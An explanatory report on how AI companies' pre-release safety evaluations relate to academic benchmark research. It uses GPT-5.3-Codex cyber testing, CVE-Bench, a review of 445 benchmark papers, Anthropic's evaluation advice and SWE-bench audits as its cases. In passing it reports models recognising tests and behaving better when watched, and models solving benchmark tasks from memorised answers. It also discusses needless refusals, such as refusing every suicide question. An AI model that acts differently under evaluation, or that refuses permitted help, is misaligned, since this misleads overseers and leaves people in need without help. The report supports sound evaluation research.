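# How AI companies' safety evaluations before release relate to academic evaluation research

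## What the two kinds of evaluation are and what each is for

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer runs or commissions on an AI model before release to inform the release decision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable general-purpose models test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Academic evaluation research is published work, mainly from universities, that introduces tests of AI systems or studies whether such tests work. The two use many of the same techniques and sometimes the same test, but for different purposes. A company has to make a decision about a particular model by a launch date, while researchers aim to produce findings or tools that others can check and reuse.

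The reports that companies now publish with their models descend from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). The paper proposed a standard document for every trained model, with test results for different groups of people, so that users and regulators could compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as traditional metrics. OpenAI and Anthropic call their versions system cards, and these now also cover severe risks and the safeguards against them.

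*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do great harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would tend to. It proposes a workflow for using the results in decisions about training, deployment and security. The paper defines "extreme" as harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that very few existing tests targeted risks of that size.

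Companies have since written this kind of testing into safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). These policies name the capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if they appear. A capability threshold is the level at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or some other action. Google DeepMind (2025) published the third version of its framework in September 2025 and added a level for harmful manipulation. The practice began voluntarily, but laws are beginning to cover it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its procedures fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice.

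### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from mathematics to law, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Benchmarks are cheap to run and their scores are fairly easy to compare, but small changes in formatting can affect the results. Anthropic reported in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5%.

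In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or to break its safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two forms. The experts may work through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far they get with the model's help.

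An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. One group might use the model while another uses ordinary internet search, with both doing a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Uplift studies address misuse the most directly of these methods, because misuse involves a person as well as a model. But they are slow to design and run, so evaluators can run them for only a few risks.

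An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and lets it act through many steps. In one scenario in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model has to detect that a server on an internal network runs a modified program, find a copy of the program, identify its flaws and use them to take control of the server. The result also depends on the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model works.

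Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. For the same coding model, OpenAI built a test of whether it keeps or deletes a user's own edits while it works. One weakness of these tests is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it will in use, a worry that evaluators raised in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

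### A company evaluation: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI went through the whole sequence when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. The risk came from its framework, which rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills, and chose a test for each skill. The skills were finding advanced exploits, automating an attack end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden.

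- For finding exploits it used professional-level "capture the flag" contests, puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. The model had 16 attempts at each and did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- For consistency it used CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications from the University of Illinois. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks, because it had trouble moving the rest onto its own infrastructure, and averaged over three attempts. The new model succeeded 90% of the time and its predecessor 87%.
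- For whole attacks it used its own Cyber Range, 15 scenarios in an imitation network, where one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. The new model passed 12 scenarios, or 80%, against 53% for its predecessor.

Two outside organisations, the security company Irregular and the evaluator Apollo Research, tested a version of the model that OpenAI describes as near-final and representative. In Irregular's tests, the model solved 86% of the network attack challenges on average, but none in a harder set built around long, multi-stage operations.

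GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI regards that as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could no longer rule it out. How much had changed since GPT-5.2-Codex is debatable. That model had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI assesses with CVE-Bench, but the two models' scores on that benchmark differed by only three percentage points, or about three of 102 attempts (34 tasks with three attempts each). The jump on the Cyber Range looks like stronger evidence of a change.

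The rating came with safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up a monitor to scan conversations for dangerous use, tracked risk by account, and required heavy users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, judged these measures sufficient based on a report that OpenAI did not publish in full but summarized in the system card, released on 5 February 2026.

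### An academic evaluation: CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench*, the benchmark in the middle of that list, began as research into how well AI agents can attack real web applications. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier tests relied on short pieces of code or contest puzzles. They started with the entries published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 in the US government's database of known software flaws, where each entry has a CVE label. They kept critical flaws in free, open-source web applications and dropped any they could not reproduce, which left 40.

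For each flaw, they set up the vulnerable application in an isolated environment and wrote a working attack to prove the task was solvable. This took 5 to 24 hours per flaw. They also defined eight outcomes that count as success, such as logging in as the administrator or creating a file in a protected place, and wrote a program to check for them.

Zhu and colleagues then tested three agent harnesses, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each harness tried every task five times, both with a description of the flaw ("one-day") and without it ("zero-day"). A run of the benchmark cost less than $100. The headline result was a success rate of up to 13%, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The results section gives 13% for zero-day and 25% for one-day, while the introduction gives 13% for one-day. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, lists the original results as at most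 10% and 12.5%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not count attacks outside the eight outcomes and that 40 web flaws from six weeks are a small sample of hacking.

The CVE-Bench paper, by Zhu and colleagues, went online in March 2025, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Peer review of this kind takes months. At NeurIPS 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, the track for evaluation research set its deadline at 6 May and announced decisions on 24 September, twenty weeks later. By default, reviewers and authors there do not know each other's names. Anyone who submits a benchmark must let reviewers inspect the code, and must make it public if the conference accepts the paper. Models keep changing in the meantime. OpenAI's 90% result came eleven months after the 13% in the CVE-Bench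 paper, though the model, the harness and the number of tasks all differ.

### Four claims between a score and a decision

CVE-Bench went into both stories, and it had to carry far more in one than in the other. A release decision that rests on a test score relies on four claims:

1. The test measures the capability or behaviour in question.
2. The system that evaluators test resembles the one that the company releases.
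3. The score bears on the threshold.
4. The threshold marks a real change in risk.

An academic paper needs to support only the first claim, provided it describes its models accurately. Researchers call this property construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and benchmark papers often offer little evidence of it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) divide it into two conditions for agent tasks. An agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the skill, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent has solved the task. They show that these conditions can fail in the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where some requests are impossible by design and the right response is to refuse. As a result, an agent that returned nothing was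 graded as successful on 38% of tasks and beat one that ran on GPT-4o.

The same group, which overlaps with the makers of CVE-Bench, applied its checklist to that benchmark and reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included the repairs, but OpenAI's 90% comes from version 1.0. That figure may well be too high, though we can't subtract 33 points from it because the correction was measured on other agents. An overestimate would have pushed OpenAI towards more caution. When a company uses a test to rule out a danger, the more worrying error is an underestimate, which can happen when a capable model fails a task for some irrelevant reason.

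How closely the tested system resembles the released one depends partly on which version is tested. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier, but acknowledges that how to define "sufficiently similar" is an open scientific question. The resemblance also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance, because users may find prompts or tools after release that the testers never tried. Refusals can also hide ability, so the institute asks for a version without refusal training, and OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, recommends testing both the model alone and the complete product with its safeguards.

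For GPT-5.3-Codex, the weak step was judging from test scores whether the model had reached the High threshold, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI defines High in terms of hardened targets, but its Cyber Range, the most realistic of the three tests, has less clutter than a real network and no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, and describes this as a longer-term ambition.

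No test of a model can establish the last claim by itself, because risk also depends on attackers, defenders and what people can already do. Evaluators approach it through threat modelling, which describes step by step how harm could come about. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) treats threat modelling as the basis for the whole evaluation. A model that gives instructions people can already find with a web search adds little danger, even if it scores highly. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four claims, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

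### The two sides compared

| | Pre-deployment evaluation | Academic evaluation research |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards | Build a reusable test, or find out whether a test works |
| Deadline | The launch; the AI Security Institute plans for anything from a few days to several weeks of testing | The conference calendar; twenty weeks from submission to decision at NeurIPS in 2026 |
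| Models available | Unreleased versions, sometimes without refusal training | Mostly models already on the market |
| Task secrecy | Often private, since published tasks can help attackers or leak into training data | Usually public, with code and data |
| Reviewer | The company's own staff and leadership, sometimes outside evaluators | Anonymous researchers in the same field |
| Place of publication | A system card on the company's website | Conference proceedings, often after an online preprint |
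| Cost of an error | A dangerous model goes out with weak safeguards, or a harmless one stays locked up | Other people build on a wrong number until someone corrects it |

The difference in pace caused friction early on. In 2023 Anthropic gave Stanford researchers access to its models for HELM, a broad academic test suite, and found that results could take months. For fairness, HELM also prompted every company's model in the same way. This left out the text format that Anthropic had trained its Claude models to expect, so Anthropic thought the scores were misleading. A uniform format is sensible for comparing models, but it is a poor way to find the limit of what any single model can do.

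Company and academic researchers often work together, and some move from one side to the other. Shevlane and colleagues included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics at Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and Montréal. The checklist paper joined seven universities with Amazon and the British institute. Companies also use outside scientists. OpenAI had biologists with doctorates write laboratory problems for its tests, and had other experts take the tests to set a human standard. This overlap once helped Anthropic catch a misleading result. Its engineers ran BBQ, an academic benchmark of social bias, and some models got a bias score of zero, which is perfect. One of BBQ's main developers, who by then worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they weren't.

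Third-party evaluators fall between companies and academics. They include government bodies like the AI Security Institute, companies like Irregular, and non-profits like METR, which tests how well models work on their own. They see unreleased models, as companies do, and often publish their methods, as academics do, though developers largely control the terms and timing of both. They also have some ties to developers. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from some free use of their products, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, and that it shares a research centre with some of their staff.

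## A review of 445 academic benchmark papers

People who make academic benchmarks have to support only one of the four claims behind a release decision, that the test measures what they say it measures, and many support it only in part. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from the leading machine learning and language processing conferences and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. Oxford led the review, and most of the team worked at universities, though the AI Security Institute also took part.

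### How the review worked

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, screened these and passed 522. The 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445. To qualify, a paper had to introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark of what language models can do, and report how some models scored on it. The team compared the automatic screening with human labels on 50 articles and found it good but not perfect, so it may have excluded some papers that belonged in the review.

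One reviewer then read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims. In GSM8K, for example, a benchmark of school mathematics, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one.

The team had a random 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a scale where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean that two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Because this is only moderate agreement, it's safer to round the review's percentages than to rely on their decimals.

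### Kinds of validity

The questions were based on several kinds of validity. Most of these ideas come from psychology, where researchers need to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

- Face validity means that a test looks right at first sight. School word problems look like a test of mathematical reasoning, so GSM8K has it. This is the weakest kind, since a test can look right and still measure something else.
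- Content validity means that a test covers all the important parts of the phenomenon. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, so its content validity is low if someone uses it as a test of hacking in general.
- Ecological validity is how well a test matches the setting in which people will use the model. Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised a test and behaved differently, and it now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.
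- Predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company describes a check of this kind. Models that often reasoned about what a test was after respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. But models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The scores therefore helped to rank models, though they were a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave.
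- Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same thing. Two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should put models in roughly the same order.
- Discriminant validity means that a test does not also track something unrelated. If a model has to answer a reasoning question in a strict data format, its score partly reflects its skill at formatting. About a fifth of the benchmarks required structured formats of this sort.
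- Criterion validity means that a test agrees with an accepted standard. When an AI model grades answers, the usual standard is the judgement of human experts. On TASTE, Anthropic's test of how well models judge proposals for safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, as reported in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

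### What the papers left out

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of concepts that researchers define in different ways or can't define clearly. So about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. This problem particularly affects safety research because, as Bean and colleagues point out, alignment benchmarks often try to measure contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Two such benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same model even if neither contains an error.

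The tasks often differed from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. Another 28.5% relied entirely on constructed tasks, such as invented conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes. In 12.3%, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on AIME problems and still fail on the same problems with larger numbers.

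Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The bar for evidence was low, since a paper could meet it by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared the models with people, and about a third compared the benchmark with others on the same subject. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

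Bean and colleagues turned these gaps into a checklist of eight recommendations for makers of benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure only that phenomenon.
3. Choose a representative set of tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
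8. Justify the claim that the test is valid.

The reviewers don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their list. GSM8K, their worked example, has a clear definition and new questions, and its makers reported variation over several runs. But it has no analysis of errors and no secret set of questions. When other researchers later wrote similar questions, models did much worse on them, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics but a less certain test of "logical reasoning". A benchmark can miss several items on the list and still be useful, as long as people don't claim too much for it.

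Some company research does well by these standards. The review cites *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as an example of how a clear definition can guide task design. It also credits them with running repeated trials, which showed that models could do some tasks they were unlikely to solve on any single attempt. This matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker can try many times.

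### Sixty correct answers out of a hundred

Leaving out statistics matters most when a score is close to a threshold. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model can solve 65% of a certain kind of task, and the model solves 60 out of 100. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from about 50% to about 70%. Because this interval includes 65%, the company can't conclude from this test that the model's true success rate is below the threshold, even though it scored 60%.

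With the same 60% score, the company would need about 370 distinct tasks to bring the top of the interval below 65%. Running the same 100 tasks again would give a better estimate of how the model does on those tasks, but little information about how it would do on tasks outside the test.

The same reasoning weakens some of the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Cyber Range had only 15 scenarios. The new model passed 12, and its predecessor's reported 53% implies that it passed eight. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is about 55% to 93% for the new model and 30% to 75% for the old one, so the two overlap. It's fairer to compare the models scenario by scenario, since both faced the same set. In the best case for a real improvement, the new model passed everything its predecessor had passed, plus four more. But if chance alone decided which model passed each of those four,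 the same model would pass all four one time in eight. The improvement may well be real, but 15 scenarios are too few to establish it. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating anyway, so the uncertainty did little harm.

An interval of this kind accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources available during a coding test could alone shift scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. Someone who compares two published scores from different set-ups could therefore misjudge which model is better, even with thousands of tasks.

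### What peer review checks and misses

All 445 papers had passed peer review. Reviewers at these conferences mostly judge whether the work is new, the method is sound and the conclusions follow. Only 16.0% of the papers included any statistics on uncertainty, and nearly half lacked evidence of validity, so reviewers evidently don't require either for acceptance.

Peer reviewers also rarely work through a benchmark's tasks, so they miss faulty ones, as they did in SWE-bench, a university benchmark of programming tasks. CVE-Bench passed peer review too, although the later check found that its first version overstated agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Finding such an error can take days of running agents and reading what they did, which is a lot to ask of an unpaid reviewer with several papers to read.

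Other problems begin only after a benchmark is published, so its reviewers could not have seen them. Bean and colleagues observe that test questions can leak into training data even when developers act in good faith. If many developers use one benchmark to guide their work, they gradually adopt the methods that suit it. Companies can also choose which results to publish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that selective reporting of commercial models had distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

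The review doesn't show whether company tests would do better or worse than academic ones on the same questions, because Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and had no access to private ones. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, so academic practice may have improved since then.

The models tested in a paper also get older during peer review. CVE-Bench tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, ten months before the paper went online and fourteen months before the conference in July 2025. By the time of the conference, OpenAI had released stronger models, including o3. One paper can't show what is typical, but a delay of this length makes the reported success rates a poor guide to what the newest models can do. The tasks stay useful for longer, as OpenAI's use of them in February 2026 shows.

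### An attempt to put a number on validity

A checklist can show that a benchmark's makers took care, but it doesn't measure how valid the benchmark is. Kearns, the review's second author, tried to measure validity in an Oxford master's thesis that went online in February 2026. He starts from the premise that people want to know whether a model can do mathematics, and care little about its score on any one mathematics benchmark. There are many flawed tests of mathematical ability, and a suitable statistical model should make it possible to combine their scores and estimate the ability behind them.

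Researchers had already tried this in two ways. Social scientists used latent factor models, which psychologists apply to human intelligence tests. These models explain the scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Computer scientists used scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. Kearns argues that because bigger models do better at almost everything, the main "ability" either method finds is largely a stand-in for size. The scaling-law approach also ignores measurement error, so it fits the noise in the benchmarks used to build it.

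In his "structured capabilities model", a language model's size affects its abilities, and those abilities produce its scores, with some error. He fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. His version fitted the data better than the latent factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

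Kearns's method improves on treating each benchmark score as an ability. It helps with convergent and discriminant validity because it uses the pattern of agreement among tests. But it predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, so it can't correct for a flaw that all the tests share, such as tasks that are much tidier than real work. Outsiders would also struggle to apply it to the newest commercial models, because companies usually keep the models' sizes secret. Nor does it connect an ability with what people could do with the model, which is the harder problem for a release decision.

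### Anthropic's recommendations

Researchers who work on company tests have made similar arguments. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments and proposes asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims their measurements support. Anthropic had already written in 2023 that many existing sets of tests were limited as indicators of either capability or safety.

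Anthropic published its fullest advice, *Building strong safety evaluations*, on 13 November 2026. The company acknowledges that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from a test of specific capabilities. By that definition, OpenAI's three hacking tests for GPT-5.3-Codex and many of the tests behind capability thresholds would not count as safety evaluations, but much of the advice still applies to them.

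Anthropic's advice overlaps heavily with the academic checklist. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists three steps that Anthropic wants developers to take first: define what they want to measure before they test, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Bean and colleagues also ask for clear definitions and uncertainty estimates. They want benchmark makers to validate any software that extracts answers from a model's output, but their checklist doesn't include checking AI graders against human judgement. Both Anthropic and Bean and colleagues warn about contamination and about scores that depend on superficial features of the questions.

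Anthropic's main example of poor validity is a test that counts refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get an excellent score but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. This recommendation fits the academic rule that a test should measure the phenomenon and nothing else, but it comes from experience with products that people use when they are in trouble.

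Some of Anthropic's advice goes beyond the academic checklist. The company recommends testing whole conversations, because people often get harmful information by asking for a little more each time. In the method Business Standard describes, one AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can differ on every run. In one scenario, the user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, so longer conversations give it more chances to fail. If it had a 2% chance of a bad answer on each turn, independently of the others, it would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the number of turns.

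Anthropic also separates observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a particular change altered its behaviour. A company needs causal tests to find out whether its safety training works, while the makers of a public benchmark usually don't. Anthropic warns that the tests can be dangerous because some run without the usual safeguards. After incidents of its own, it stopped running many tests that give models internet access, at least temporarily, and began monitoring web-search tests as they ran.

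Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for outside researchers applying to the company's $5 million grant programme, is more specific about sample size. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 different items for complex tests with several turns and at least 1,000 for simple ones. For a score near 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 items and 3 with 1,000. Bean and colleagues set no minimum but ask benchmark makers to justify their sample size. They also ask makers to compare results on a reused dataset with results on the original, and to explain how their benchmark differs from others on the same subject. The wellbeing guidance covers neither point, which is reasonable because academic benchmarks build on one another, while a company may need a test for only one product.

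### Whether Anthropic follows its own advice

There is some evidence that it does. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, after an improved check flagged 11 cases in which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got eight of them right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Publishing such a small correction suggests that the company takes contamination seriously. However, BrowseComp measures skill at research, and a mistake in its score matters little to whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's research on computing resources also concerned tests of skill, in that case at coding.

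The company asks grant applicants to be more open than it can easily be itself. It tells them to release enough, such as code and data, for a third party to reproduce their results. Companies often keep their own tasks private for good reasons, but outsiders then can't check the definitions, graders or sample sizes unless the system card describes them in detail. A proposed reporting standard for system cards would require that detail.

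Anthropic's advice on measurement also leaves open how a company gets from a result to a decision. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that readers still had no idea what kind of higher number would have led to the opposite decision. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by its overall impression, which gives good results most of the time, but he doubts that this method would catch a sudden leap by a model. Better definitions, graders and error bars would not answer his complaint. An error bar helps with a decision only if the company has stated in advance which value the error bar must stay below.

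## SWE-bench: a university benchmark that companies adopted and dropped

Error bars also can't correct for broken tasks, and SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from Princeton University and the University of Chicago, had many of them. OpenAI repaired the benchmark with help from its makers and used the repaired version to raise a model's official risk rating. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it had found more faults and signs that models had seen the answers.

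### How a bug report becomes a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted the problems in *SWE-bench* to be closer to real software work than the short, self-contained puzzles in earlier benchmarks, so they took them from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users of a project report a bug or ask for a feature in an "issue", and a programmer responds with a proposed change to the code, called a pull request. If the programmer also adds tests, the issue and pull request together provide a problem, a solution and a way to check other solutions.

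The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without the programmer's fix and kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the code as it stood before the repair (438,000 lines on average). The model writes its own change without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the change fixes the problem, and others (a median of 51 per task) check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

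In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It solved 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had edited. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after 2023 and found that most models did about equally well on both, which suggested that the models weren't relying on memorized fixes. The researchers noted that anyone could keep extending the benchmark with issues newer than a model's training data. The versions that companies later used were fixed sets, so this protection weakened with every new model.

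### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that some of the tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. One came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test passed only if the repaired function gave a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

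To find tasks like this, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. The most common complaint, raised for 61.1% of the tasks, was that the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Jimenez and Yang, the first two authors on the original paper, co-wrote the announcement.

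GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the old one. Part of the gain came from a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we'd expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks at every level. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the material in training, since it all came from public code.

### From a score to a risk rating

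OpenAI wanted a better SWE-bench partly for its safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including "model autonomy". A model reached Medium autonomy if it could either carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, or do well-specified coding tasks on a "standalone, toy, or handcrafted repository". High required open-ended machine-learning research on a real codebase. Under the framework, OpenAI could release models that rated Medium or below after safeguards were applied.

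In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's autonomy as Low. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first model to reach Medium. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) attributed the rating to SWE-bench Verified, where o3-mini had scored 61%. A slightly different version from the released one achieved that score using OpenAI's internal tools. The launch version scored 39% with Agentless, a simpler public harness. An earlier model, o1, had scored 48% without reaching Medium, so the case for rating o3-mini as Medium depended heavily on the harness.

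SWE-bench also fits the Medium threshold poorly, because it uses large, real projects while the threshold's definition mentions toy ones. A good score is therefore strong evidence that a model has reached Medium, but a poor score is only weak evidence that it hasn't. GPT-4o arguably already met the coding half of the definition, since it could fix a third of the problems in Verified.

The new rating changed little, because o3-mini was already rated Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A High rating would have stopped the release unless safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI decided that the model's research skills were too weak for High, partly because it scored 0% on a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own staff. But OpenAI suspected that the model scored zero because it was confused about the format for using tools, as it kept calling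 a tool that didn't exist. The score was therefore weak evidence for the decision, which may well have been right anyway, since the model also did badly on other tests of research skill.

OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new version, lists a category for AI self-improvement instead of one for model autonomy. The new version ties safeguard requirements to the High and Critical thresholds, so the Medium rating that SWE-bench Verified had supported no longer mattered.

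### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found.

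They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.
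- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The error rate of the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model, o3, often failed, and broken tests cause failures, so faulty problems are bound to be more common in that group. The audit found about 82 faulty problems (59.4% of 138), which means at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. It didn't cover the other 362 problems. o3 passed those consistently, so their tests can't be rejecting every correct solution, but some might accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures would miss.

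OpenAI also looked for contamination, having noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, that would have added about six percentage points to its score, as much as the whole field had gained in six months.

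OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to try to get the answers from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced parts of some original repairs or problem descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This is good evidence that all three had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI published only examples, with no estimate of how many tasks each model had memorized.

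### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its tasks also come from changes in real software projects, but they are longer. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set.

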